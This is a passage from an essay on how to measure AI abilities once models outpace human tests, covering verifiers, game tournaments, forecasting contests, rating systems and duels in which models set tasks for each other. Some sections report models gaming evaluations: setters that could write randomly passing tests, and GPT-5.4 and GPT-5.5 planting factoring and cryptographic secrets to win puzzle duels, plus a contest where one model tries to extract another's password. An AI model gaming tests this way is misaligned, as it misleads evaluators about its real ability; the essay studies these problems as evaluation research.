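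This is a good answer to the complaint about money, but time is a bigger problem. A test that takes six months to build may already be saturated when it comes out. Many of MirrorCode's early tasks were, and Adamczewski admits he underestimated how fast models would improve. He guesses that AI doubles his working speed, and more engineers could prepare tasks in parallel. Burnham recommends publishing a small trial version first and changing course if models solve it. He adds that even a test saturated on release shows what models can now do. That is true, but such a test no longer helps to tell the best models apart.

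Some of the work is hard to speed up. Burnham reviews every submission to Open Problems, and he doesn't think AI systems are good at finding unsolved problems that are interesting and checkable. Verifiers also go wrong. The log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* shows that the group dropped two problems in July because their verifiers could not reliably recognize a correct solution. It dropped another in September because any counterexample might be too large to check. Epoch AI sells access to the verifiers to help pay for new problems, but the only buyer so far is OpenAI, whose models the benchmark tests.

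Models are getting through open problems quickly. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its internal model about 4,000 problems and released results on 372 of them, 63% of which were full solutions. It puts the cost at very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result. Epoch AI's list grew by 36 problems in six months. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since Epoch AI needs problems with checkable answers, but they suggest that models could use up such problems faster than mathematicians can prepare them.

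### What a program can and cannot check

Both designs need answers that are hard to find but easy to check. Mathematical objects with stated properties, faster programs, and software that must reproduce known behaviour all fit this description, but much of mathematics does not. Dan Romik, another member of the editorial board, notes that a disproof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, would suit Open Problems better than a proof, which would not qualify, because a program could check a counterexample.

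*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Alpöge proved the hypothesis with internal Claude models. Open Problems could not have included this proof, one of AI's greatest mathematical achievements. It also could not have included many lesser results, since only 21% of the 372 results in OpenAI's release are counterexamples and most of the others are general proofs.

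Lean can check general proofs, but writing them in Lean can take enormous effort. An OpenAI model settled an Erdős conjecture about distances between points with an 18-page proof. The Lean version was 1.2 million lines long, mainly because the proof relied on a deep theorem that nobody had yet put into Lean. According to Leech and colleagues, 42% of the results in OpenAI's release came with a complete Lean proof, and mathematicians have to read the rest. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and 14 others had needed repairs, which is normal in research mathematics. Someone must also confirm that each Lean statement means the same as the original problem.

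Easy checks are rarer outside mathematics and programming. A program can time an algorithm, but it can't judge whether a legal argument is persuasive or a historical interpretation is sound. Results in AI research may be easy to measure, but Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) notes that realistic experiments can require more computing power than a benchmark can practically provide. It also raises the possibility that models given more time to think keep improving at tasks where they can measure their progress, but level off at tasks that are harder to check. If so, tests that are easy to check would increasingly overstate the models' other abilities.

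Epoch AI suggests testing models on hard-to-mark work by entering them for prizes at research conferences or submitting their articles to law reviews. This would allow much more varied tests, but only while judges can understand two entries well enough to tell which is better.

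## The case for games between models

No expert has to judge a game between two models, because the rules determine who won. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other side's loss, the difficulty comes mostly from the opponent. Chess has the same rules for beginners and champions, but a champion is much harder to beat. As models improve they face better opponents, so the test gets harder without anyone writing new questions. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* made this argument in August 2025 to introduce a series of game tournaments.

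Chess and Go programs are the best evidence that such a measure can keep working above human level. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and chess programs, known as engines, have kept improving since. The highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. The engine Stockfish had passed 3700 by August 2025, according to Chessdom's *o3 OpenAI wins Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Chess*. Stockfish is clearly stronger, though the two ratings aren't quite on the same scale because engines get theirs mainly from playing each other.

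*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (David Silver and colleagues, 2017) reports ratings for successive versions of Google DeepMind's AlphaGo. The version that beat the champion Lee Sedol was rated 3739, AlphaGo Master 4858 and AlphaGo Zero 5185. All three were better than the people who might have judged their moves, but the ratings still predicted results. AlphaGo Zero's lead of 327 points over AlphaGo Master implied about 87 wins in 100 games, and it won 89.

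### Kaggle Game Arena

Google DeepMind and Kaggle, Google's platform for data science competitions, opened Game Arena in August 2025 with a chess exhibition for eight language models. OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok in the final by four games to none. Chessdom reports that, for the first rating list, each pair of models played at least 40 matches with text input only, no tools and no check that their moves were legal. The ban on tools matters because a model that could run programs might run the chess engine Stockfish. Google said at the time that Stockfish would beat every leading language model "without a doubt".

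*Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) announced the addition of poker and Werewolf, a party game in which villagers try to work out from conversation which players are secretly werewolves. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) explains that by November the main ranking covered 39 models and ten games, not including Werewolf. Nothing is hidden from the players in chess, checkers, Dots and Boxes, Lines of Action and Four in a Row, but some information is hidden in poker and Dark Hex. In Bargaining, two models divide a set of items without knowing how much the items are worth to the other model. The game isn't zero-sum, since both sides get nothing if they fail to agree, but the ranking still records which model did better. In Word Association and Coin Game, each team consists of two copies of one model.

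With 39 models there are 741 possible pairings in each game, so Game Arena saves money by playing fewer matches between models that are clearly unequal. After each batch of results, a program estimates the confidence level for which model in a pair is better. Above 95%, it reduces the planned number of matches, for example from 100 to 78 at 98%. This cut the total by about 62%, to 147,015 matches, which still cost $1.44 million. Poker accounted for almost three quarters of that cost because each match lasts 100 hands.

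The overall rating comes from a Bradley-Terry fit in which every game has equal weight, and the average rating of 15 older models serves as the anchor. These are the ratings of the top five models and of Claude Opus 5, which came eighth:

| Model | Overall | Chess | Checkers | Poker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 424 | 1648 | 1375 | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 361 | 1372 | 1076 | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 356 | 1315 | 1319 | – |
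| GPT-6 Astra | 313 | 1437 | 1328 | 439 |
| GPT-5.5 | 284 | 1245 | 1119 | 412 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 248 | 693 | 1162 | 375 |

The top three models have no poker rating because the poker results date from early October. The weakest model in each game is rated zero, so ratings can't be compared between columns or with human ratings. Gemini 4 Carbon's chess rating of 1648, for example, doesn't mean it plays like a club player rated 1648. The pool also has no chess engine, so the results don't show how far the models are from Stockfish. The results do reliably separate 693 of the 741 pairs of models, and by that measure Game Arena is far from saturated.

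*ZeroSumEval* (2025) extends competition between models beyond traditional games. Besides chess and poker, it includes a debate, a contest in which one model tries to get another to reveal a password, and a mathematics quiz in which the models write the questions. The models of early 2025 played the familiar games competently but had trouble writing new, difficult questions.

### Programs that play for their authors

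The ban on tools makes Game Arena unlike ordinary work, in which a model can write and run programs. *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) instead has models write programs that play for them. Its six arenas include poker, a tank battle and Core War, in which programs try to disable each other in shared computer memory. In each of a tournament's 15 rounds, each model gets up to 30 steps to edit its code, and then the two programs compete without further help. Both models receive the records of the match, but they keep nothing from earlier rounds except what they have written into their own files.

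Each pair of the eight models played ten tournaments in each arena, 1,680 in all. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first with a rating of 1389, followed by GPT-5 with 1360 and o3 with 1343, and Qwen3 Coder came last with 952. The order varied a great deal between arenas. GPT-5 mini, for instance, came second in poker and last in Core War.

Human programmers were still well ahead of the models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not win a round against a program by a human expert. Yang and colleagues also ranked 58 human-written programs for one arena and 264 for Core War, and had models try to beat them one after another. No model reached the end of either list. These results are a year old and today's models may do much better, but the human programs don't change, so later tests can use them as reference points.

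Yang and colleagues conclude that models adapt badly after a setback. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of its rounds overall but less than a third of the rounds right after a loss. Part of this drop would appear even if models adapted well, because a model loses most often to strong opponents and faces the same opponent in the next round.

Yang and colleagues also argue that constantly improving opponents provide "a perpetual learning signal that doesn't saturate". This is true only as long as better programs are possible, which depends on the arena.

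### Forecasts settled by events

In a forecasting tournament, entrants give probabilities for questions such as whether a parliament will pass a certain law by June, and the organisers score the forecasts once the outcome is known. The answers cannot leak because they are not yet known when entrants submit their forecasts.

The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of its professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in summer 2026. The score is logarithmic, so on yes-or-no questions a lead of 20 points means that the professionals typically gave about 22% more probability to what then happened, and a lead of 0.26 means about 0.3% more. The summer difference could easily be chance (p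 = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still individually outscored every bot.

*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on August 20 a bot led the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and bots, with 661 points, ahead of a person with 621. AI systems held the top two places when the contest ended in September, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but he had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people. He also cites the Forecasting Research Institute's July announcement that AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its benchmark, ForecastBench.

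Forecasting has a ceiling that chess lacks, because better opponents don't make the future harder to predict. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and no available information would improve that estimate. One forecaster says 70% and another says 65%. On the same logarithmic scale, the first gains 100 × ln(0.70/0.65), or 7.4 points, on the second if the event happens, and loses 100 × ln(0.35/0.30), or 15.4 points, if it doesn't. The average gain is 0.7 × 7.4 − 0.3 × 15.4, or about 0.56 points per question, but the standard deviation is about 10.5 points. The average gain would reach twice its standard error only after about 1,400 independent questions of this kind. Once the best forecasters are all this close to the limit, a tournament of ordinary length can't separate them.

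Prediction markets pit traders against each other, since a trader can profit only by being more accurate than the current price. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports one company founder's claim that his system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months. Founders whose systems lost money have less reason to mention it, so such stories give little idea of how well a typical system does.

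### Cycles and copies

A single rating assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will usually beat C, which isn't true of every game. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time and C beats A 70% of the time, as in a noisy version of rock-paper-scissors. If all three pairs play equally often, each model wins half its matches, and the Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same rating. It therefore predicts a 50% chance of winning for every match, when the true chance is 70% or 30%. More matches won't correct this, because single ratings can't represent a cycle.

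Copies cause a related problem. A fourth model, D, that plays exactly like C would win half its matches against C. It would also give B a second opponent that B usually beats, and A a second opponent that A usually loses to. If all pairs again played equally often, B's rating would rise by about 35 points relative to C's, and A's would fall by about 35. The ratings would then predict that B beats A 60% of the time, although A would still beat B 70% of the time and no model would have got better or worse. A developer that enters several similar models can therefore change how other developers' models rank.

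David Balduzzi and colleagues proposed a solution called Nash averaging in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018). It uses a game in which two people each secretly choose a model, and the payoff is the logarithm of the odds that one person's model beats the other's. In the three-model cycle, the only strategy an opponent can't exploit is to choose each model a third of the time. A model's score is its average payoff against opponents drawn in those proportions, which here is zero for all three. Adding a copy of a model no longer changes the scores. If D, a copy of C, joins, the strategy splits C's third equally between C and D, and every score stays at zero.

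But Nash averaging can discard a lot of information. If one model beats all the others, the best strategy is to always choose that model, so every other model's score depends only on how it did against the leader. Two models that each lose to the leader 60% of the time get the same score, even if one of them beats the other 95% of the time. The method also needs a result for every pair, whereas Game Arena saves money by inferring some of the order from matches against shared opponents. And it correctly rates the models in the cycle as tied, but can't predict which will win a particular match.

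To predict matches in a cycle, a rating system needs more than one number per model. Balduzzi and colleagues give model i a rating r and, in the simplest version, two further numbers u and v, so that

log-odds that i beats j = r_i − r_j + (u_i v_j − v_i u_j)

This can reproduce the 70% cycle exactly, but it requires estimating more numbers, and the list no longer shows who will beat whom.

Other researchers borrow from voting theory and treat each match or game as a vote on which model is better. Suppose A beats both B and C 55% of the time, while B beats C 95% of the time. With equal numbers of matches, B wins 70% overall and A only 55%, so Bradley-Terry ranks B first even though A usually beats it. Soft Condorcet Optimization searches for ratings that contradict the fewest votes, and it ranks A first. Plomecka and colleagues cite a study in which it did better than Elo on real data from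 Atari video games. But its ratings reflect the order of the models more than the size of their advantages, and a user may care more about B's large advantage over C than A's narrow lead. Voting can't produce a winner in a pure cycle either.

How much this matters depends on the pool. Plomecka and colleagues admit that their overall rating assumes each model has a single strength across all ten games. Gemini 4 Carbon, the overall leader, came last of 39 in one game. At an earlier stage, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly equal overall ratings, but Claude Opus 5 did better in every board game except chess, and GPT-5.6 Sol won at poker by 118 matches to 82. When Plomecka and colleagues simulated adding each of the top three models to the pool as a newcomer, its rating settled 61 to 71 points too low. The program had stopped the one-sided matches early and given the newcomer mostly close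 ones, which pulled its rating towards the middle.

The order of the models is more robust than their ratings. Six other ways of combining the games gave similar rankings, and each kept at least four of the top five models. Cycles may also be rarer among very strong players. Wojciech Czarnecki and colleagues argue in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) that cycles in real games are most common at middling skill and decline towards the top.

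### Draws and solved games

Games can saturate too, because most have a limit to how well anyone can play. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved in 2007 that perfect play by both sides in checkers leads to a draw. Two perfect players would therefore draw every match and get equal ratings. If a nearly perfect player drew 98% of its matches against a perfect player and lost the rest, the perfect player would score 51%, a lead of only 7 rating points. This limits the ratings that players can reach in checkers, even though the Elo scale itself has no upper limit.

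In Four in a Row, the first player can always force a win. Game Arena has each model play both first and second, so two perfect players would win one match each. Neither Four in a Row nor checkers is saturated for language models yet, though the top three models in checkers are only 56 points apart, compared with 211 in chess.

Nobody has solved chess, but engines already draw most of their games. When DeepMind's AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, it won 155, lost 6 and drew 839, as Silver and colleagues reported in 2018. Counting a draw as half a win, AlphaZero scored 57%, which corresponds to a lead of about 52 Elo points. It won 96% of the games that were not drawn.

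Organisers of engine tournaments now start many games from openings that give one side an advantage. The engines play each opening twice, swapping sides, and an engine wins the pair if it wins with the better side and draws with the worse. This works only when the advantage is close to the border between a draw and a win. If it is too small, both games are draws, and if it is too large, each engine wins once. As engines improve, organisers have to find new openings that separate them, much as test writers look for harder questions.

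Another option is to move to a larger board or a new game. Google hopes for an endless supply of new environments. Inventing a game is easier in one respect than writing a hard exam, because the inventor doesn't need to know how to play it well. But someone still has to keep inventing new games, and ratings from the old game don't carry over to the new one.

### Game skill and other abilities

Google argues that playing a game well takes the same kind of planning and adapting as solving hard scientific and business problems. If a general-purpose model plays a game well without special training in it, that may reflect broader ability. The case gets weaker once developers train for the game. Stockfish, for example, plays chess better than any person but can do nothing else. Games are also unusually easy to train for, since a model can play against itself millions of times and every match can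 be scored by the rules.

The Game Arena results already show that a model's rating in a game can be only loosely linked to its ability at other tasks. In chess, o3, a model from 2025, is rated 931 and the much newer Claude Fable 5.1 is rated 763, so o3 would be expected to take about 72% of the points in a match between them. In programming the order is reversed. Claude Fable 5, the predecessor of Claude Fable 5.1, scored 95% on SWE-bench Verified, while o3 consistently solved fewer than three quarters of the problems. Contamination may have inflated the higher score, but it is unlikely to account for such a large difference.

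Using many games helps because a model is less likely to be good at all of them for some narrow reason. Plomecka and colleagues also had 15 AI researchers rate how much each game depends on abilities such as planning, language and reasoning about other players, and used the ratings to profile each model. These profiles show which kinds of game a model is good at. They rest on opinions about what each game requires, so they can't show that a model with a high planning score would plan a research project well.

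CodeClash is closer to paid work, because the models have to write, test and maintain software, but its arenas are smaller and more self-contained than most real systems. Forecasting is the easiest to justify, because a government or company can use a better forecast directly, whether or not the system that made it is good at anything else.

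## The case for models setting tasks for each other

In sixteenth-century Italy, mathematicians made their names by winning public contests in which they set problems for each other. *MathDuels* (Xu, Jin et al., 2026) describes a famous one. In 1535 Antonio Maria Fior challenged Niccolò Tartaglia, and each left 30 problems with a notary. Whoever solved more of the other's problems within 50 days would win. Tartaglia solved all of Fior's problems, while Fior solved none of Tartaglia's.

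Fior's problems all required solving one type of cubic equation. His teacher, Scipione del Ferro, had left him a secret method for solving it, but Tartaglia worked out the method for himself. The spectators didn't need to know the method to see who had won, because a solution is easy to check. For example, x = 2 solves x³ + 6x = 20, since 8 + 12 = 20.

A contest in which contestants set problems for each other has no fixed ceiling, because they can always set harder problems as long as they can solve them. *The Token Games* (Henniger and Poesia, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI. If a model could solve a problem that people have not solved, it could win duels by setting that problem, whereas an examiner who needs to know the answer in advance could not use it.

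### From training to testing

Machine learning researchers first used setters and solvers for training. In the asymmetric self-play of Sainbayar Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2017), a setter acted in a simulated environment and a solver had to repeat or undo its actions. The setter's reward grew with the extra time the solver needed, which favoured tasks just beyond the solver's ability. Sébastien Racanière and colleagues (2019) rewarded the setter for goals that were achievable, varied and suitably difficult. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Andrew Zhao and colleagues had one language model write and solve its own programming tasks, and used a Python program to check the answers. The setter received no reward for tasks that the solver always or never solved.

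Training can still work despite grading mistakes that would ruin a test. When there is no answer key, *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) counts the solver's most common answer as correct. The solver can still learn from this if that answer is usually right. But if a ranking used the same rule, a model that was the only one to find the right answer would be marked wrong.

Training also rewards the setter for tasks of moderate difficulty, while a contest rewards it most when its opponent fails. A setter could game either reward. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) gives the example of a setter that can change the tests for a programming task. It could write a test that passes at random half the time, which would make the task look moderately difficult even though the solver could learn nothing from it.

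In *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval* (Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown, 2025), models wrote short programs over 50 rounds and asked each other what the programs would output. The evaluators ran each program to get the right answer, and the model that wrote it supplied nine wrong ones for multiple-choice questions. A model doesn't have to know the answer to its own question, so a weak model can write one that only strong models get right. In a trial with six models, the weaker ones could reliably rank the stronger ones. Models also tended to write questions that suited their own abilities.

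### Puzzles that a program can check

The Token Games is closer to the Italian duels, because the setter must show that it can solve its own puzzle. Each puzzle is a Python function, and the solver has to find an input for which it returns True. Here is a simple example:

```python
def mystery(x):
    return (10000 <= x <= 99999
            and str(x) == str(x)[::-1]
            and int(x**0.5)**2 == x)
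```

This function returns True only for a five-digit square number that reads the same backwards. The setter submits the function with a sample solution, such as 12321, which is 111². A program then runs the function on the sample. If the setter had submitted 12421, which isn't a square, the function would return False and the solver would get a point without doing anything.

Since 12321 works, the solver now gets the function without the sample solution or the setter's notes. It might answer 69696, which is 264² and also makes the function return True, so the round is a draw. If the solver fails, the setter gets a point. The models then swap roles. After 14 rounds, the model with more points wins the duel, and a Bradley-Terry fit turns the results of all duels into ratings.

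The current tournament has 18 entrants, two of which are models run a second time with less reasoning. Each pair played six duels, three with each model setting first, for a total of 918. The tournament cost $2,348, whereas Humanity's Last Exam offered $500,000 in prizes for its questions.

GPT-5.4 was the best entrant in both roles. The table shows its results with those of four other models:

| Model | Opponents' valid puzzles solved | Own puzzles with a wrong sample solution | Own valid puzzles that beat the opponent |
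|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 6.2% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 97.6% | 9.7% | 42.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.2% | 3.6% | 29.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.7% | 10.5% | 37.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69.5% | 3.2% | 1.9% |

The tournament is close to saturated at the top as a test of solving puzzles. GPT-5.4 failed 5 of 455 valid puzzles and GPT-5.5 failed 12 of 494, a difference that could be luck. GPT-5.4 also never had to solve its own puzzles, which were the hardest in the tournament. Setting puzzles separates the models much better. When three other models later tried all the valid puzzles, they solved 23% of GPT-5.4's and 96% of Claude Haiku 4.5's.

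Wrong sample solutions often come from arithmetic errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro set a puzzle based on the equation u² − 61v² = 1, which Pierre de Fermat posed as a challenge in 1657. Its theory was right, but it got a long multiplication wrong and lost the round. GPT-5.5 gave a wrong sample solution for 10% of its puzzles at its normal setting and for 66% when it reasoned less.

Setters see the puzzles from earlier rounds and make later ones harder. Solvers failed 16% of the valid puzzles in the first round and 26% in the last.

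Henniger and Poesia compared the ratings with scores on five other tests. The rank correlations were 0.84 with ARC-AGI, 0.77 with both GPQA Diamond and the text-adventure test TextQuests, 0.72 with SWE-bench Pro and 0.69 with Humanity's Last Exam. Each comparison covers only 13 to 17 entrants, so these figures are imprecise. The 95% interval for Humanity's Last Exam runs from 0.26 to 0.91, and neither that correlation nor the one with SWE-bench Pro is significant under the strictest correction for multiple comparisons. Still, models that do well in the duels generally do well on questions written by people. The comparison can't show whether this will continue once models have saturated the other tests. Henniger and Poesia expect that stronger models might win with puzzles less and less like the problems people set.

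### Mathematics with a model as judge

Many mathematics problems don't fit into a function that returns True or False. MathDuels allows any problem whose answer is a single mathematical expression, but it then needs a judge.

Each of its 19 models wrote 30 problems, 570 in all, across six fields of mathematics. The models worked in three stages: they wrote themselves instructions for creating a hard problem in a given field, followed those instructions to produce a problem and an answer, and then rewrote the problem to require deeper reasoning. Xu and colleagues tested these stages with four strong models as problem writers. Solvers got 5% of the problems wrong when the writers produced them in one step, 10% when the writers first wrote instructions, and 25% when they used all three stages.

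Every model attempts all the problems it didn't write. A program checks whether each answer is equivalent to the author's. If any answer isn't, GPT-5.4, the verifier, reads the problem, the proposed answers and the solvers' reasoning. It decides whether the problem has exactly one answer and, if so, selects it. It rejected 11 problems and kept 559.

The verifier can also overrule the author's answer. DeepSeek V3.2 wrote a sound functional analysis problem but gave the wrong answer, while 15 of 17 solvers correctly answered 1/π.

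Xu and colleagues fit the Rasch model to the results. A model's solver rating is its ability, its author rating is the average difficulty of its valid problems, and its overall rating is the mean of the two. In the author rating, a problem counts for less if its author answered it wrongly. Suppose a model wrote several problems that it answered correctly, with an average difficulty of 1500, and one of difficulty 1900 that it answered wrongly. The harder problem counts as 1500, so the model can't raise its rating by writing problems that are too hard for it.

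GPT-5.4 was the best solver, with a rating of 2268 to Gemini 3.1 Pro's 2214. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the better author, by 1624 to 1473, and came first overall, by 1919 to 1870, though the overall lead is within the margin of error. Grok 4.20 is a clearer example of how a model can rank higher at one skill than the other, since it came seventh as a solver and last as an author.

Technical language didn't make a problem hard. GPT-5.2 wrote a topology problem full of specialist terms, which 17 models solved, and a short problem about colouring the corners of a 12-sided polygon, which only 11 solved.

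On 39% of the valid problems, every solver was right, but Xu and colleagues argue that the test will get harder as stronger models join. To test this, they treated Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 as newcomers and picked the three best solvers among the other models. At least one of those three was wrong on 27.6% of the newcomers' problems, compared with 8.0% of the problems by the remaining 17 models. The 27.6% figure is doubtful because Xu and colleagues base it on 275 problems, while two models with 30 each would have written only 60. The newcomers' high author ratings do support the argument, however.

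GPT-5.4 is both a contestant and the judge, but this apparent conflict of interest seems to have made little difference. When Gemini 3.1 Pro repeated the verification on 414 problems, the two models agreed 97.5% of the time on whether to keep a problem. They chose different answers to only two problems, and each was wrong once. But most of the models could solve most of these problems. On problems that nearly every model fails, two verifiers could easily make the same mistake.

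### Harder tasks without a duel

Models can also write tests without competing. *AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2025) treats test writing as a search. A person specifies the qualities the questions should have, such as difficulty and an important topic, and a language model looks for questions that fit. *AutoBencher* also gives the model resources such as reference documents or Python, so it can write questions that would be too hard for it without them.

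*Automating Benchmark Design* (Dsouza, Vishwakarma and colleagues, 2025) describes BeTaL, a system in which a designer model adjusts the settings of a template written by people. In one template, the task is to work out where particles end up after moving and turning on a grid, and the designer chooses the size of the grid, the number of moves and other settings. A program then generates problems with known answers, the model under test attempts them, and the designer adjusts the settings based on the score. After ten rounds, the system keeps the settings that came closest to a target score, such as 50%. With GPT-5 as the designer, scores on the final tests differed from their targets by an average of 5.3 percentage points on the grid task and 13.2 on simulated airline customer service. The template limits how difficult the problems can be, so people still have to write a new one once models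 master the hardest settings.

*BenchEvolver* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes larger changes. It starts from a programming problem that models already solve and changes the solution first, so that the old method no longer works. It then writes a matching problem statement and tests, and runs the new solution to get the expected outputs. This order makes a mismatch between the problem and its answer less likely. With GPT-5.4 mini as the writer, 97.7% of the accepted problems were valid, compared with 79.3% when it wrote the statement first.

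Wu and colleagues give an example called "Copy Arrays". The task is to count the lists of numbers that have the same differences between neighbours as a given list and keep each entry within given bounds. Every such list comes from adding one constant d to every entry of the original. If an entry is 1 and its new value must lie between 2 and 4, then d must be 1, 2 or 3. Each entry limits d to a range like this, and the answer is the number of values of d that fall in every range.

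The new version replaces addition with XOR, an operation that compares two numbers bit by bit. For the same entry and bounds, the allowed values are now 2, 3 and 5. They no longer form an unbroken range, so the old shortcut fails and the solver has to work through the binary digits. Models solved the original in all eight attempts and the new version in four.

Across eight models, the average success rate fell from 87.0% to 45.7% on problems that BenchEvolver derived from the hard part of LiveCodeBench, and from 96.5% to 69.6% on those from the medium part. Some drop was inevitable because BenchEvolver keeps a new problem only if a panel of target models does worse on it. But models outside the panel did worse too. On the hard problems, GPT-5.5's success rate fell from 97.1% to 62.3% and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 83.7% to 23.2%. The models that wrote the problems also did worse on them than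 on the originals.

A published set of model-written problems is a fixed test, which developers can train on. Wu and colleagues had the small model gpt-oss-20b write new problems and then trained it on them. Its score on a separate set of hard problems rose from 40.0% to 45.1% after training on the original problems alone, and to 48.7% after training on the original and new problems together. A published set will therefore probably saturate as well, and someone will have to generate a new one.

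### Running out of hard tasks

Ratings in Henniger and Poesia's duels have no maximum, but a duel can separate two models only if at least one of them can write a valid puzzle that the other fails. Their claim that models can't saturate the duels therefore depends on models continuing to write such puzzles. Of the 12,852 puzzles in the tournament, 28% had a wrong sample solution, opponents solved 56%, and only 16% won a point for the setter.

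Suppose two models never make a mistake in their own puzzles, and each solves 98% of the other's. The probability that they solve all 14 puzzles in a duel is 0.98¹⁴, or about 75%, and each such duel ends without a point. Detecting a small difference between the models would therefore take a great many duels. This will happen if models keep getting better at solving puzzles without getting better at writing them.

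A model can avoid this limit by setting problems that are hard for any solver. Unfortunately, the easiest way to make such a problem is to choose the answer first and build the problem from it.

### Planted secrets

*How to measure intelligence beyond human scale* (Han, Moschopoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses factoring to show why it isn't enough to make the setter commit to an answer. Suppose a setter picks two 300-digit primes, multiplies them to get N, and asks for a factor of N other than 1 and N. It can prove that the puzzle has a solution by giving one of the primes. A computer can do the multiplication in a fraction of a second, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the primes from N with today's computers. The setter wins because it has a number that the solver doesn't. The paper compares this to asking, "What number am I thinking of?"

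Fior's problems also relied on a secret, but it was a method that a good enough mathematician could rediscover. With a randomly chosen prime, the solver has no such method to find. If both models build a secret into every puzzle, they draw with seven points each, so the test saturates even though no puzzle is easy.

Something like this already happens in the Token Games, whose instructions don't forbid it. GPT-5.4 beat Grok 4.20 with a six-line function that concealed a factoring problem. The intended factor was 2¹²⁷ − 1, a well-known prime. GPT-5.5 set 27 puzzles based on elliptic-curve cryptography, which no other entrant used. For now, setters are limited because they must do long calculations without running code. In one of its elliptic-curve puzzles, GPT-5.5 got one digit of a 64-digit constant wrong and lost the round. This limit will weaken as models make fewer errors, and it would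 disappear if they could run code.

A ban on cryptography wouldn't stop setters from planting secrets, because they can do it with ordinary arithmetic. A setter could list 200 random numbers of 60 digits each, add up half of them and ask which ones give that total. The verifier in MathDuels might also accept a question with a planted secret, such as "What is the smallest prime factor of N?", because it has exactly one answer and the setter's answer is easy to confirm.

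SKATE avoids planted secrets by asking only what a program will output. The question contains everything needed to work out the answer, so the setter has no private information. In the factoring example, the solver would get the two primes and have to multiply them. But a setter can make the calculation longer without making it more interesting. It can also string tasks together, a trick that *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* describes for training. If a solver has a 90% chance on each of ten independent tasks, it has only a 35% chance of getting all ten right. SKATE rejects questions that are too similar to the setter's earlier ones. This stops a model from winning every round with the same trick, but the model can still write tedious questions.

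Another safeguard is to count a task only if some other model can solve it. For LiveCodeBench-Plus, a test built partly from BenchEvolver's problems, Wu and colleagues leave out any problem that eight models together solve in less than 5% of attempts. This removes planted secrets, but it also removes sound problems that only a future model could solve. In a duel, such a rule would stop a model that is far ahead from showing its lead with problems only it can solve. Han and colleagues' SepaRank method has a similar effect because it rewards setters for questions that some solvers get right and others get wrong.

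The most promising safeguard for duels is to make the setter solve its own puzzle again without its notes. A model that chose a prime at random would then have no advantage over its opponent, while a model with a better method could use that method again. When Henniger and Poesia tried this after the tournament, GPT-5.4 solved 82.8% of its own valid puzzles and GPT-5.5 solved 96.0%. The failures don't all come from planted secrets, since a model can also fail a fair but difficult puzzle on a second attempt.

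GPT-5.4 would still be the best setter if puzzles that nobody solved, including the setter on a second attempt, were excluded. It set 670 valid puzzles, and 99 of them were unsolved in this sense. Without those 99, its puzzles would have beaten the opponent 58% of the time instead of 64%, and the same correction lowers GPT-5.5's figure from 42% to 41%. The second attempt didn't affect the official ratings, so setters had no reason to prepare for it. If it did count, a model could choose secrets that it would be likely to guess again, such as a famous prime. Evaluators could make this harder by having the setter replace the constants in its puzzle with random ones before the second attempt.

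## Model-set tasks that no person can check

The Token Games and MathDuels both need a program or a model that can check answers. Much expert work can't be checked this way. Once models surpass lawyers at legal analysis, for example, even lawyers may be unable to tell which of two readings of a contract is better.

In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, Manheim argues that AI could become far better than the best people without anyone being able to tell in fields where expert opinion is the only measure, because there is neither competition nor a way to check answers. He asks how someone in 1970 might have measured progress in computer chess. Grandmasters could have graded each program's moves, and for decades their grades would have ranked the programs well. By the late 1990s this would have stopped working, because the moves that grandmasters prefer aren't always the ones that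 win, and a program that saw further than the graders would have lost marks for it. People know how strong chess programs are today because the programs play each other. In mathematics, people can measure ability by checking proofs that they could not have found themselves.

Manheim also gives examples from medicine. Suppose a model detects cancer on a scan that looks clear to every radiologist. If the answer key consists of radiologists' opinions, the model's correct answer counts as an error, and a better model would lose points on more such cases. Checking on the patients a year later would show that the model was right, but Manheim doubts that anyone would bother. He thinks treatment advice is even harder to evaluate, because doctors would reject advice that looked harmful to them and never find out whether it would have worked.

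These medical problems seem solvable, though slowly and at some expense. A clinical trial can compare a model's treatments with doctors' treatments even if nobody understands the model's reasons. The argument is stronger for questions that no later event settles, such as the causes of a war or a question of legal principle. Two recent methods try to evaluate models without an answer key or a judge who understands the whole task.

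### Proving one error

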